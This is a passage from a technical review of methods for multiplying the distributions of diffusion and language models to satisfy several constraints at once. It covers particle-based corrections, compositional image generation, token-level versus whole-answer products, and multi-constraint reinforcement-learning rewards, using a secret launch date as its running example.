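Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, keep the naive steps but run many candidate pictures at once. Each candidate has a weight that corrects for the difference between the naive sampler and the intended product. If both models have an exponent of ½, the logarithm of the weight falls at the rate

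(g²/8) · ‖∇ log p1(x) − ∇ log p2(x)‖²,

where g measures the randomness of the sampler's steps. A candidate therefore loses weight wherever the models' gradients disagree. The sampler regularly draws a new set of candidates in proportion to the weights, which duplicates the heavy ones and removes the light ones. The weights need no extra calls to the network because the sampler has already computed both gradients.

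In the example with two bell curves, the gradients disagree more the further a candidate lies from zero, so distant candidates disappear first and the spread shrinks toward its correct value. When the exponents are 1, a candidate's weight rises where the gradients point the same way and falls where they oppose each other. This can solve the problem with pictures A, B and C, where small MCMC steps could not cross the gap. Between A and C, one gradient points left and the other right, so candidates there lose weight, and copies of candidates near B replace them.

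With exact gradients and infinitely many candidates, the method samples the product exactly, but real experiments have neither. Skreta and colleagues tested it on 14 pairs of proteins, designing molecules to bind to both proteins in a pair and estimating the binding with software. Molecules designed for only one of the proteins beat known molecules on both in 32 percent of cases. Averaging the gradients for the two proteins gave 25 percent, and the correction raised that to 28 percent. Larger exponents combined with the correction gave the highest share. The differences between the 32, 25 and 28 percent results are weak evidence, because the standard deviation of each is larger than the percentage itself.

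Duplicating candidates also reduces variety. In a test with the image generator SDXL, the candidates in a batch ended up almost identical, though this test corrected the guidance for single prompts instead of multiplying two prompts. Skreta and colleagues could either keep one picture from each batch of 64 or shrink the weights. Shrinking the weights restored variety but made the correction inexact. Neither duplicating candidates nor MCMC fixes errors in the learned gradients, which Soiffer and colleagues find can matter more than the sampling error.

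### Placing several objects in a scene

Bradley and colleagues kept the standard sampler and varied the background model. They trained diffusion models on rendered scenes and requested objects at up to nine locations.

Multiplication produced pictures with several objects when each model generated one object in an otherwise empty scene and the background model generated empty scenes. None of the models had been trained on pictures with more than one object. The pictures got worse as the number of objects increased. The theory assumes that each object affects only the pixels around it, but objects cast shadows and can hide one another, and these interactions become more common with more objects in a scene.

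Next, Bradley and colleagues kept the one-object models but replaced the empty background with the unconditional model, which generates a single object at a random location. Requests for many objects now often produced images with no objects, which fits the earlier calculation that an unconditional background dims each object.

As the theory predicts, the unconditional model worked much better as a background when the training scenes were cluttered. Each scene contained one to five objects, and the label gave the location of one of them. The products could then show more than five objects, although artifacts appeared at high counts. The limit of five makes the locations somewhat dependent, since a scene that already has five objects can't contain a sixth, but the trained model sometimes drew six despite this limit in its data.

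Du and colleagues also trained on scenes with one to five shapes, which helps explain why they could use the unconditional model as a background. Bradley and colleagues show their own results as sample pictures, not success rates, so the comparison shows which backgrounds work better but not by how much.

### Colors, animals and hats

Objects at different locations mostly change different pixels. Colors are a harder test because two colors can change the same red, green or blue values in a pixel. Against a gray background, a yellow object stands out mainly in the blue channel, where its values are low. Blue, cyan and magenta objects have blue-channel values similar to the background's and stand out in the other channels. Bradley and colleagues found that yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, as the theory predicts, but not with brown, gray, green or red ones.

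The same pattern appeared with flat squares on a plain background. Red, green and blue squares could be combined with one another. A request for a red square and a yellow square produced only the yellow one, because yellow mixes red and green and so also uses the red channel.

A change of coordinates could give red and yellow separate channels, so the composed distribution is correct in theory, but the sampler still fails to draw from it. Adding Langevin steps did not help, so the repair by Du and colleagues has limits even when the target distribution is correct.

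Bradley and colleagues reproduced the problem in a small numerical model with exact gradients, where the correct product has four equally likely outcomes. When the second color used the first color's channel at full strength, the sampler almost never produced two of the four outcomes. When it used that channel at 30 percent strength, the sampler produced those two outcomes only slightly less often than it should have. Multiplication can therefore still be useful when constraints share some features.

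With SDXL, Bradley and colleagues got an unexpected result when they multiplied "photo of a dog" by "photo of a horse", but multiplying "photo of a dog" by "photo, with red hat" worked as intended. Both products used Langevin steps and the unconditional background, but the dog and the horse both determine the main subject, while adding a hat doesn't change it. Multiplication also worked when they combined a version of SDXL fine-tuned on 30 photographs of one dog with the original SDXL, prompted for an oil painting in the style of Van Gogh. Those two models had learned their constraints separately, as a developer would want when building a policy by multiplying constraints. These are individual pictures, so they don't show how often each combination works.

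### When the training data link two attributes

Even a good sampler and a suitable background cannot help if the separate models have learned the wrong distributions. As reported earlier, Gaudi and colleagues multiplied a model's distributions for a digit and a color and found that the product failed much more often when some pairings were rare or missing in training. Their explanation starts from what a model learns about a single attribute. A model that draws a 4 without a specified color learns

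p(x | 4) = Σ p(x | 4, color) · p(color | 4),

where the sum runs over the colors and p(color | 4) comes from the training data. In the experiment with missing pairings, most digits appeared in only two of ten colors. If blue was not one of the two for the digit 4, the distribution for "4" contains almost no blue 4s, and the distribution for "blue" contains almost none either. Both describe the training data correctly, but the conditional formula needs distributions from a world in which digit and color vary independently.

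Gaudi and colleagues measure the dependence by using the diffusion model as a classifier. The most probable label for a picture is the label that best helps the model remove noise from it. They compare the model's probability for each digit–color pair with the product of its separate probabilities for the digit and the color. The average gap, measured as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, was 0.16 when all pairings were equally common, 0.30 when some were rarer and 2.75 when some were missing. A Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 1 bit, so these numbers must be on another scale, and only their order is informative.

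Their remedy, CoInD, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

‖∇ log p(x | c1, c2) − ∇ log p(x | c1) − ∇ log p(x | c2) + ∇ log p(x)‖².

The penalty is zero when a direct request for both attributes gives the same gradient as the conditional formula. With more than two attributes, training applies the penalty to randomly chosen pairs.

A two-dimensional example shows how this lets a model extrapolate. Suppose that the training data form clusters at (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the combination at (1, 1) is missing. The conditional formula puts its samples between the second and third clusters. If the penalty is zero for the observed combinations, the formula gives a cluster centered at

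(1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1),

which is correct. The calculation multiplies the two clusters that have one attribute each and divides by the cluster that has neither, just as Bradley and colleagues divide by an empty scene.

Gaudi and colleagues compared the penalty with training a separate model for each attribute and with training a single model in the usual way. All three methods then combine the attributes by multiplication. The table gives the percentage of pictures with every requested attribute. When some combinations were missing from training, the test used only those combinations.

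| Pictures | Combinations in training | Separate models | Single model | Single model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | All equally common | 96.4 | 98.2 | 99.99 |
| Colored digits | Some rarer | 82.6 | 86.1 | 99.95 |
| Colored digits | Some missing | 10.9 | 7.4 | 52.4 |
| Solid shapes, six attributes | All | 91.2 | 83.8 | 95.3 |
| Solid shapes, six attributes | Some missing | 62.1 | 51.6 | 91.1 |
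| Faces | No smiling men | 24.2 | 10.6 | 8.8 |

Training the models separately does not prevent the problem, because each model still learns the accidental links in its data. The penalty usually helps a lot, but the 52.4 percent success rate for missing digit–color pairs averages some pairs that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with others that almost never did.

On faces, the penalty gave the lowest success rate. Its pictures were much closer to real photographs of smiling men by a standard measure of realism, but some of the smiles were faint. Increasing the exponent on the smile made the smiles easier for the classifier to detect. The penalty worked better when Gaudi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a larger pretrained model, on the same faces. It raised the product's success rate from 14 to 49 percent, while a direct request for a smiling man succeeded 59 percent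 of the time.

In a companion paper, *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data* (2025), Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti removed blond women from the training pictures. A standard diffusion model then produced the requested attributes in 41 percent of its pictures, and some of its blond women had beards. The penalty raised the rate to 85 percent, compared with 97 percent for a standard model trained on every combination.

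Lower dependence generally went with higher success, and reducing the dependence directly usually raised the success rate, which is stronger evidence than a correlation alone. But part of the penalty's benefit came from a better model of the unseen digit–color pairs rather than from making multiplication valid, since the penalty also raised the success rate of direct requests for those pairs from 33 to 69 percent.

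The penalty is hard to apply to policies that developers have trained separately. It requires a single model that can respond to each constraint alone, to both, and to neither. It also requires examples labeled for both constraints, which separate learning is meant to make unnecessary.

### Requiring something to be absent

Non-disclosure requires that an answer not contain something. Image researchers usually express such a requirement by dividing by the distribution of pictures that have the unwanted property. This worked less well than asking for properties to be present. On the solid shapes, with every combination in the training data, Gaudi and colleagues found that the ordinary model succeeded in 84 percent of requests for six attributes. When they expressed one of the six by ruling out the alternatives, it succeeded in 48 percent, and the penalty raised this only to 55 percent.

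Part of the problem is that division uses 1/p(c | x), while the chance that a picture lacks property c is 1 − p(c | x). Suppose one picture has a 1 percent chance of containing the unwanted property and another has a 0.01 percent chance. Their chances of lacking it are nearly equal, at 99 and 99.99 percent, yet division favors the second by 100 to 1. Division therefore strongly favors pictures with lower values of p(c | x) even when all of them almost certainly meet the requirement.

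A developer who trained a policy to disclose secrets and divided by it would run into the same error. Training a policy on the probability that an answer doesn't disclose secrets avoids this, because the product then contains the correct factor.

### What carries over to language policies

The image experiments suggest that constraints combine better when they are independent. Combining objects in separate places, a dog with a hat, or colors in separate channels worked better than combining constraints that affect the same features. But the red and yellow squares show that independence in some set of features is not enough if the sampler cannot use it.

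Language models that generate one token at a time have no noise levels, so the error from adding gradients cannot occur in them. Their sampling problem, as noted earlier, is that multiplying policies token by token only approximates the product over complete answers.

The failures caused by a poor background or by accidental links in the training data do not depend on noise, so they could also affect text. If most helpful answers in the training data disclose something, a policy trained for helpfulness may learn to disclose it, much as the model for "4" learned its two colors. We cannot tell from the image results how often this happens, because a digit and its color are easy to vary separately, whereas an answer's helpfulness and its discretion can depend on the same sentence.

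## What happened when language models were multiplied

A language model writes one token at a time, so a developer can multiply two models in two ways. One is to multiply their probabilities for the next token, rescale, draw a token and repeat. The other is to multiply their probabilities for complete answers and rescale only once. The formulas in the earlier sections describe products of complete-answer probabilities, but most experiments multiply token by token because this needs only the next-token probabilities that the models already compute.

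### Early products of language models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used a token-level product to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy of the model, the expert, on inoffensive online comments and another, the anti-expert, on toxic ones. Each token's probability was then

p(token) ∝ p_base · (p_expert / p_anti-expert)^α, with α = 2.

Sampling was limited to tokens that the base model already rated as likely, so a large ratio could not introduce nonsense. For 52 percent of ordinary prompts, GPT-2 produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts. The product reduced that to 13 percent. The text became somewhat less fluent, with perplexity (a measure of how poorly a larger model predicts the text) rising from 25 to 32.

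The expert alone lowered the rate only to 46 percent and raised perplexity to 41. It had learned to be inoffensive, but also to write like an online commenter. The anti-expert had learned the same commenting style, so dividing by it removed much of that style. Liu, Sap and colleagues note that their formula could include several experts, but they did not try this.

In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) combined several attributes, such as cheerfulness, simplicity and an interest in sports. Each attribute became stronger as its weight increased. They measured the attributes separately, so the results do not show how often one text had them all.

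Multiplying language models can lose one of the attributes being combined. Dekoninck and colleagues asked Llama-2-13B what a UFO is, using one prompt to speak as a human and another to speak as an alien. Multiplying the token probabilities from the two prompts gave an answer that sounded almost entirely human. An alien's odder words are so improbable for a human speaker that they rarely appear in the product's output. When they took the larger of the two probabilities for each token instead, the answer sounded like both. But each token then has to suit only one of the speakers, so combining helpfulness and non-disclosure this way would let the helpful policy write out the secret.

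### Why the two products differ

Suppose that the launch month, May, is secret, and a user asks the assistant when advertising should start. In this invented example, only three answers are possible, each two tokens long. "At launch" is useful and safe, "In May" reveals the month, and "In time" is safe but useless.

The policy trained for helpfulness begins with "In" 80 percent of the time and follows it with "May" 99 percent of the time. The policy trained for non-disclosure begins with "In" half the time and follows it with "time" 99 percent of the time. Both policies always follow "At" with "launch".

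| Answer | Helpfulness policy | Non-disclosure policy | Whole-answer product | Token-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In May | 0.792 | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.40 |
| In time | 0.008 | 0.495 | 0.037 | 0.40 |
| At launch | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.927 | 0.20 |

The token-level product leaks the month 40 percent of the time, compared with less than 4 percent for the whole-answer product. Both policies are likely to begin with "In", so the token-level product usually does too. The policies differ on the next word, but the token-level product can't change the "In" it has already produced, and it continues with "May" or "time" with equal probability.

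The lost information is in the rescaling. At step t, the token-level product divides by z_t, the sum of the multiplied probabilities over all possible next tokens. This is the overlap Z for a single token. Multiplying these numbers back in recovers the whole-answer product:

whole-answer product(y) ∝ token-level product(y) · z_1 · z_2 · … · z_T,

where T is the number of tokens in y. After "In", z_2 is only 0.0198, because the policies agree on almost nothing. After "At", it is 1. The token-level product rescales both to 1 and so treats a dead end like a good start. The two products are identical if z_1 · z_2 · … · z_T is the same for every answer.

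### Favorite physicists and authors

Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed a task called prompt intersection in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023). In this task, a model has to find a completion that is likely after each of several prompts. Chan and colleagues used it to compare the two products. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping for physicists who also wrote books.

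Chan and colleagues used a search guided by the token-level product to find 200 completions, then calculated each one's probability under both products. The token-level product gave too much probability to bland completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The words "a" and "my" are plausible after either prompt, so they get high probability at the first step even if they lead to completions that neither prompt makes likely. "James Baldwin" got low probability under the product because he is likely to be named as an author but not as a physicist.

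As a check, Chan and colleagues computed the probability GPT-2 assigned to each completion of "My favorite physicist and author is". These probabilities had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-answer product and 0.090 with the token-level product. The second correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is strong evidence that the products can rank the same answers very differently, but it comes from one pair of prompts and a small model. The 200 completions also came from a search that favored the token-level product, so it may have missed good answers. If a model follows a combined prompt well, a developer can use that prompt instead. A product is more useful when no single model has learned both constraints.

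### Sequential Monte Carlo

A similar problem arises when developers enforce a rule by blocking forbidden tokens. Lew and colleagues asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Blocking tokens that broke the rule still let the model write "mortg", which has five letters but leaves no natural way to continue. A filter for launch dates would have the same weakness, since it would allow "The launch is on", which discloses nothing yet but leads naturally to a date.

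Their remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial answers at once and keeps track of how promising each one is. For a product of two policies, it works as follows:

1. Start several empty answers, called particles, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend every particle by one token drawn from the token-level product.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by z_t, the overlap that the rescaling removed.
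4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights. This copies the promising answers and drops the others.
5. Repeat until all the answers are complete, then pick one in proportion to its weight.

In the advertising example, suppose that eight of ten particles begin with "In" and two with "At". All ten have the same weight after the first token. After the second, the weights of the "In" particles shrink by a factor of about 50 relative to those of the "At" particles. The two "At launch" particles then have 93 percent of the total weight, as in the whole-answer product. Skreta and colleagues correct products of image models in much the same way.

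The method becomes exact as the number of particles grows, but a small number can miss the good answers. With ten particles, there is an 11 percent chance that all of them begin with "In". If they all do, reweighting and copying cannot produce "At launch", because no particle can change its first token.

Combining models is also slow. On a task of writing structured data in JSON, Chan and colleagues measured 0.33 seconds per answer for Llama-3.1-8B alone, 1.93 seconds for a token-level combination and 4.62 seconds for ten particles. Models that divide text into tokens differently have to be combined byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds per answer.

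### Products, minimums and averages

Chan and colleagues then tested several ways of combining two prompts for the same task. The average takes the mean of the two probabilities of an answer, the minimum takes the smaller one, and the product multiplies their square roots. They rescaled each combination over whole answers and sampled with ten particles. The table shows the probability, in percent, that Llama-3.1-8B gave to correct answers.

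| Task | Better single prompt | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Writing JSON | 86.1 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

An average cannot beat the better prompt, because its expected accuracy is the average of the two accuracies. The small exceptions in the table probably arise because ten particles only approximate the average. A product can do better if both prompts often lead to the right answer but lead to different wrong ones, since multiplying suppresses any wrong answer that only one prompt makes likely.

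MMLU was the exception, with no combination beating the better prompt on any of the three models. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining prompts helps when both do moderately well on the same question, and helps little when one already succeeds or both fail. The same reasoning may explain why Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on GSM8K with the product (77.2 percent) than with its better prompt (84.8 percent), since the other prompt scored only 66.8 percent.

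Sampling the whole-answer product more accurately usually helped. On word sorting with Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the token-level product put 26.2 percent of its probability on correct answers, the same as the better prompt. Sampling with ten particles raised this to 28.5 percent, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Most of the improvement came from the particle weights. Turning off the copying step changed the results for the minimum by less than a percentage point.

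These benchmarks do not test whether multiplying models satisfies different constraints at once. Both prompts set the same task, so an answer that is probable under both is more likely to be correct. A policy trained for helpfulness and one trained for non-disclosure have different objectives, and the answer most probable under both may be a vague one.

Under the minimum, a policy that strongly favors an answer cannot make up for another policy's low probability. In the original launch-date example, the minimum of the two trained policies leaks the date 19 percent of the time, less than half as often as the plain product. It gives the intended plan 39 percent of the time, about three times as often as the plain product. Its joint satisfaction rate is 39 percent, close to the 42 percent for the product divided by the base policy. Unlike that product, the minimum doesn't require access to the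 base policy.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with complete answers from the start. For two policies, it draws an answer from one of them at random and accepts it with a probability equal to the smaller of the two policies' probabilities for that answer, divided by the average of the two. If it rejects R answers in a row, it returns no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the sampler produces unsafe answers at most R times as often as the safer policy does, under any definition of unsafe.

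In the launch-date example, the non-disclosure policy leaks 3 percent of the time. With R = 5, the sampler would leak about 11 percent of the time, within the guaranteed limit of 15 percent, but would fail to answer 43 percent of the time. It could fail much more often on long texts, because even harmless language models may rarely assign similar probabilities to the same long text. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on images and synthetic distributions, not on text.

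### Specialists that take turns

None of this machinery is necessary when z_t is always 1. Kumar and colleagues identify a case in which that happens. Suppose that each specialist model behaves exactly like the base model except during one stretch of the text, when it uses its special skill, and that no two specialists' stretches overlap. They combine the specialists token by token and divide out the base model:

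p(token) ∝ p_1 · p_2 / p_base.

When a specialist's skill is not in use, its distribution equals the base model's and the two cancel, as in the proof for factorized conditionals. The product is then p_1, p_2 or, if neither skill is in use, p_base. Each already sums to 1, so multiplying token by token gives the same distribution as multiplying over whole answers.

The part of the output where a skill applies can depend on what the model has already written. Kumar and colleagues imagine a trigonometric proof in which the base model handles the algebra and two specialists have each learned one identity. The product would apply each identity at the right step, as long as no step requires both.

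They first tested the idea on tiny models that copied strings of letters. One replaced every A with K, another replaced every M with B, and their product made both replacements in every test string. They then multiplied two versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one trained for mathematics and the other for coding. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Base model | Mathematics model | Coding model | Product |
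|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2 | 50.2 | 3.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH | 16.3 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 3.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 33.9 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 39.4 |

The product kept most of the mathematics model's ability and scored slightly higher than the coding model on both coding tests, solving ten more of the 164 problems in HumanEval+. The mathematics model did much better than the base model on HumanEval+, so its skill extended beyond mathematics. The theory's condition therefore does not hold exactly, and the product may have done better at coding because the two skills overlapped helpfully.

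Each test also requires mainly one specialist at a time. Writing a program that had to contain a correct mathematical derivation would come closer to requiring two at once. Kumar and colleagues always chose the most probable next token, so these results don't show how well samples from the product would perform.

With more than two specialists, the product often wrote what looked like a complete program and then continued with gibberish. Kumar and colleagues suspect the specialists differed in when they would stop. As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose that at the end of a program the base model would stop with probability 0.9, the coding model with 0.95, and two other specialists with 0.5 each.

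Combining the coding model with one of the other specialists gives a 68 percent chance of stopping. Adding the third specialist requires a second division by the base model, and the chance falls to 19 percent. The base model gives continuing so little probability that dividing by it twice makes continuing more likely than stopping. A system that always picks the more likely option would stop with two specialists but continue with all three.

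### Constraints that affect every token

A model must maintain non-disclosure throughout an answer, unlike a skill it uses for only one stretch, because it could reveal a secret at any point. Kumar and colleagues extend their theory to properties such as writing style, which have no tokens of their own, but their proof equates the token-level and whole-answer products by leaving out the numbers z_t. This is valid when specialists take turns, because each z_t is then 1, but not in general.

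Suppose that half of a base policy's answers are formal and half are funny, independently of each other, and that an answer opens with "Esteemed" exactly when it is both. One trained policy is always formal and another is always funny, and each otherwise behaves like the base policy. The whole-answer formula correctly opens every answer with "Esteemed". The token-level formula does so only 75 percent of the time. The other 25 percent of its answers begin differently, so they cannot be both formal and funny. Because formality and humor are independent here, the error comes entirely from multiplying one token at a time.

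Some attributes that affect every token combine well by other means. *It Takes Two* trained models on token-level products of two privacy teachers and still improved the joint satisfaction rate. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) combines a target language with behaviors such as refusing or being truthful by adjusting a model's internal activations instead of multiplying policies. Across nine models, one method scored from 79.7 to 85.3 out of 100, depending on the language.

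Those results are harmonic means of the separate scores, which fall sharply if one score is poor but don't measure how often a single output satisfies every constraint. Language may also be unusually easy to combine with other attributes, since a model can express in French almost anything it can express in English.

Research on copyright offers a closer parallel to keeping a secret. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), Abad, Donhauser and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate sets of 3,000 texts until each had memorized its own set. A passage that one model has memorized should be improbable under the other, so multiplying them should prevent copying while keeping what both have learned about writing.

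The token-level product, with an exponent of one half on each model, did not prevent word-for-word copying of training text. Abad and colleagues prompted the models with the beginnings of training texts and measured the longest passage that each output copied exactly. The table shows the average length of these passages, in characters, for the 5 percent of outputs that copied the longest ones. In each pair, the first figure is for texts memorized by the first model and the second is for texts memorized by the second model.

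| Texts | Memorizing model alone | Token-level product | Weights that depend on the text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics abstracts | 1,398 / 1,571 | 342 / 163 | 56 / 49 |
| Python programs | 1,470 / 1,394 | 273 / 285 | 70 / 68 |
| Stories | 1,316 / 1,142 | 37 / 31 | 28 / 26 |

Copying can survive the multiplication because an overconfident model can override the other model's low probability at every word. If the memorizing model is almost certain of a word and the other gives it a probability of 0.01, a whole-answer product would reduce the answer's weight by a factor of about 0.1, so a passage with 50 such words would become practically impossible. The token-level product removes this penalty by rescaling the probabilities after every word.

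Abad and colleagues change the exponents at each step to take some account of how probable the text so far is under each model. If it is much more probable under one model than under the other, that model gets less influence over the next word. This tends to keep the text about equally probable under both models, which a passage memorized by only one of them would not be. The method doesn't need particles, but it doesn't sample from the product of the models' distributions over whole answers either.

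The protection caused little loss of usefulness. On new programming problems from the APPS benchmark, the adjusted combination solved 47 percent, compared with 45 percent for the plain token-level product and about 43 percent for each model alone. On two other coding tests, it did about as well as the models alone. Copying was measured on different prompts, so these results do not give a joint satisfaction rate.

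A developer could try the same approach with the launch date by multiplying a model that has the date in its instructions with one that does not. The model without the date would have no information favoring it, and both could still help with the marketing plan. But the adjustment begins only after the text has become more likely under one model than the other, and a date may take only two or three tokens. The copied passages that remained in the experiment were about 50 characters long, which is short by copyright standards but easily long enough to contain a launch date.

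## Constraints whose acceptable outputs barely overlap

Policies that share no output have no product. If they overlap slightly, the product exists but consists mostly of outputs that at least one policy rarely produces. A product can also fail when the policies overlap well, because the base policy may almost never produce a good answer and the policies' shared outputs may all be mediocre.

Two language models always share some possible outputs unless a developer removes unlikely tokens before multiplying. Suppose an answer so far reads "The launch is in" and the developer keeps only each policy's five most likely next words. If the helpful policy's list contains only months and the non-disclosure policy's list contains none, the program would have to divide by zero to normalize the product. That error would at least alert the developer, whereas a tiny overlap produces no error.

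### How rescaling hides a small overlap

Let one source be a bell curve with variance 1 centered at −m, and the other the same curve centered at m. Their product is

p1(x) p2(x) = (1/2π) · exp(−m²) · exp(−x²).

The last factor is a bell curve centered at 0 with variance ½, whatever the value of m. The distance between the sources affects only the constant in front, which rescaling removes.

| | Centers at −1 and 1 | Centers at −4 and 4 |
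|---|---|---|
| Density of each source at 0 | 0.24 | 0.00013 |
| Overlap, Z | 0.10 | 0.00000003 |
| Product after rescaling | Centered at 0, variance ½ | Centered at 0, variance ½ |

Sources centered at −1 and 1 have the same product as sources centered at −4 and 4. In both cases, the product looks confident because it is narrower than its sources. Suppose an output meets a constraint if it lies within 2 units of that source's center. With centers at −1 and 1, 84 percent of the product's outputs meet both constraints. With centers at −4 and 4, no output can meet both, and more than 99 percent of the product's outputs meet neither.

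A small overlap also makes the product sensitive to errors in the sources. Suppose training leaves a flaw in the left source, so that 1 percent of its probability follows a wider bell curve with the same center and a standard deviation of 10. With centers at −1 and 1, the flaw accounts for only 0.4 percent of the product. With centers at −4 and 4, it accounts for more than 99.9 percent, and the product's center moves from 0 to about 3.9. The product then nearly matches the right source, and the left one has almost no effect. This happens because the original sources gave so little probability to the same outputs that even a slight error outweighs their overlap.

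### When the shared outputs are mediocre

In the launch-date example, the base policy gives a 5 percent probability to C, the useful plan that works for any date. Suppose it never produced C and gave that 5 percent to D, the vague filler, instead. The table compares the base policy conditioned on both judges' approval in the two cases.

| | C has 5% under the base policy | C has 0% |
|---|---|---|
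| A: plan with the date | 13% | 18% |
| B: refusal | 14% | 19% |
| C: plan for any date | 43% | 0% |
| D: vague filler | 30% | 63% |
| Joint satisfaction rate | 42% | 18% |
| Overlap Z of the two trained policies | 0.056 | 0.065 |

Vague filler becomes the most common answer, and the joint satisfaction rate falls by more than half. The overlap between the policy trained for helpfulness and the one trained for non-disclosure still rises slightly, because both can produce filler and overlap doesn't measure the quality of the shared outputs.

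A very small base probability is almost as bad as zero. If the base policy produced C once in a million answers, training on the product of the grades with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of C relative to D by about 134, but C would still make up less than a thousandth of the trained policy's answers.

### Training without a reward to reinforce

That calculation assumes training reaches the optimum. In practice, reinforcement learning scores only the answers the model produces during training. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer earns zero, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

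When pass/fail rewards are multiplied, each added constraint makes this more likely. Suppose a model meets each constraint half the time, independently of the others, and training samples eight answers per prompt. With two constraints, all eight answers fail about 10 percent of the time. With six, only one answer in 64 meets every constraint, and all eight fail 88 percent of the time. Joint successes are rarer still when constraints conflict. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, still applies a pass/fail reward to prompts with two to six constraints that the answer must satisfy together.

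Grades between 0 and 1 avoid this stall but can reinforce the wrong answer. If the launch-date assistant never samples C, D has the highest product of the remaining answers, at 0.27, so training makes vague filler like D more common.

In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared multiplying pass/fail rewards with averaging them. They trained three small language models on about 16,000 instructions, each with more than five constraints, and measured the share of prompts on seven benchmarks for which the response met every constraint. Averaging gave the higher share in 17 of the 21 comparisons, though usually by less than two percentage points, even though the product reward is exactly this measure. Averaging can give the same reward to two responses that fail different constraints, but it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, which the product does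 not.

Their remedy, HiR, keeps the product reward and changes the instruction. Training samples six responses to each instruction and picks two that failed. For each of the two, it rewrites the instruction without the constraints the response missed and counts the response as a success on the new version. The same response still earns zero under the original instruction, so the model can learn which words in the instruction made the difference. HiR selects for variety among the failures early in training, and later for the number of constraints met. The table gives the share of prompts with every constraint met on three of the benchmarks.

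| Model and benchmark | Before training | Product | Average | HiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CFBench | 31.3 | 39.2 | 38.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 40.5 |

HiR beat both other rewards in all 21 comparisons. It suits constraints that a user writes into a prompt and could leave out, such as a length limit. But a developer may want non-disclosure to hold whether or not the prompt mentions it. In that case, replaying a leak as a success on an instruction without the secrecy requirement would train the model to disclose what it should keep secret.

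*ScopeIF* (2026) instead adds partial credit for near misses, but the total is always less than the credit for fully meeting one more constraint. A response that fully meets m of n constraints gets a reward of at least m/n and less than (m + 1)/n, depending on how badly it violates the rest. The reward still weights all constraints equally, so with two constraints, a helpful answer that leaks gets at least half the maximum reward, whereas a strict product would give it zero.

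### Finding the first success

Partial credit helps only if some answers come closer to being correct than others. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task on which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded. The model had to find the path from the center of a star-shaped graph, which had ten branches of ten nodes each, to the end of a given branch. They tried GRPO without its usual scaling of rewards, two methods that reward useful intermediate steps, and one that encourages the model to succeed in at least one of several attempts. All four stayed at zero on this graph, although they solved a smaller one on which the model initially succeeded about 20 percent of the time.

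The rewards for intermediate steps failed because they depend on whether a step raises the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If no continuation reaches it, every step gets zero reward. Prakash and Buvanesh then used a stronger model to finish the partial answers, which gave about half of the steps a nonzero reward. The model being trained still didn't learn the task, and its responses often degenerated into repetition. The researchers suspect that the stronger model's continuations were too unlike those of the model being trained.

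Mixing in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes solved the problem without any change to the algorithm. Some other easy graphs did not work. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches, and with five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly without backtracking. In both cases it learned to solve the easy half of the training set but not the hard half.

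This suggests that easier prompts for a conjunction should keep both difficulties, as a simple request that still involves a secret does. Prompts that test only helpfulness or only discretion may resemble the graphs that removed one of the difficulties. The graph experiment doesn't test this directly, and easier prompts can also backfire. *POPE* (2026) reports that mixing easy and hard problems often speeds up learning on the easy ones while progress on the hard ones stalls or reverses. Its method uses known solutions to guide the model's own attempts at hard problems.

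In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a form of multiplication to try to produce a correct answer when all eight of a model's answers to a problem are wrong. Their method, PICO, gives a second model an expert's solution to read. At each step of generating a new answer, PICO keeps only the tokens that are among the most likely under both models, then draws one according to the first model's relative probabilities. If the new answer is correct, it replaces one of the eight failures in training.

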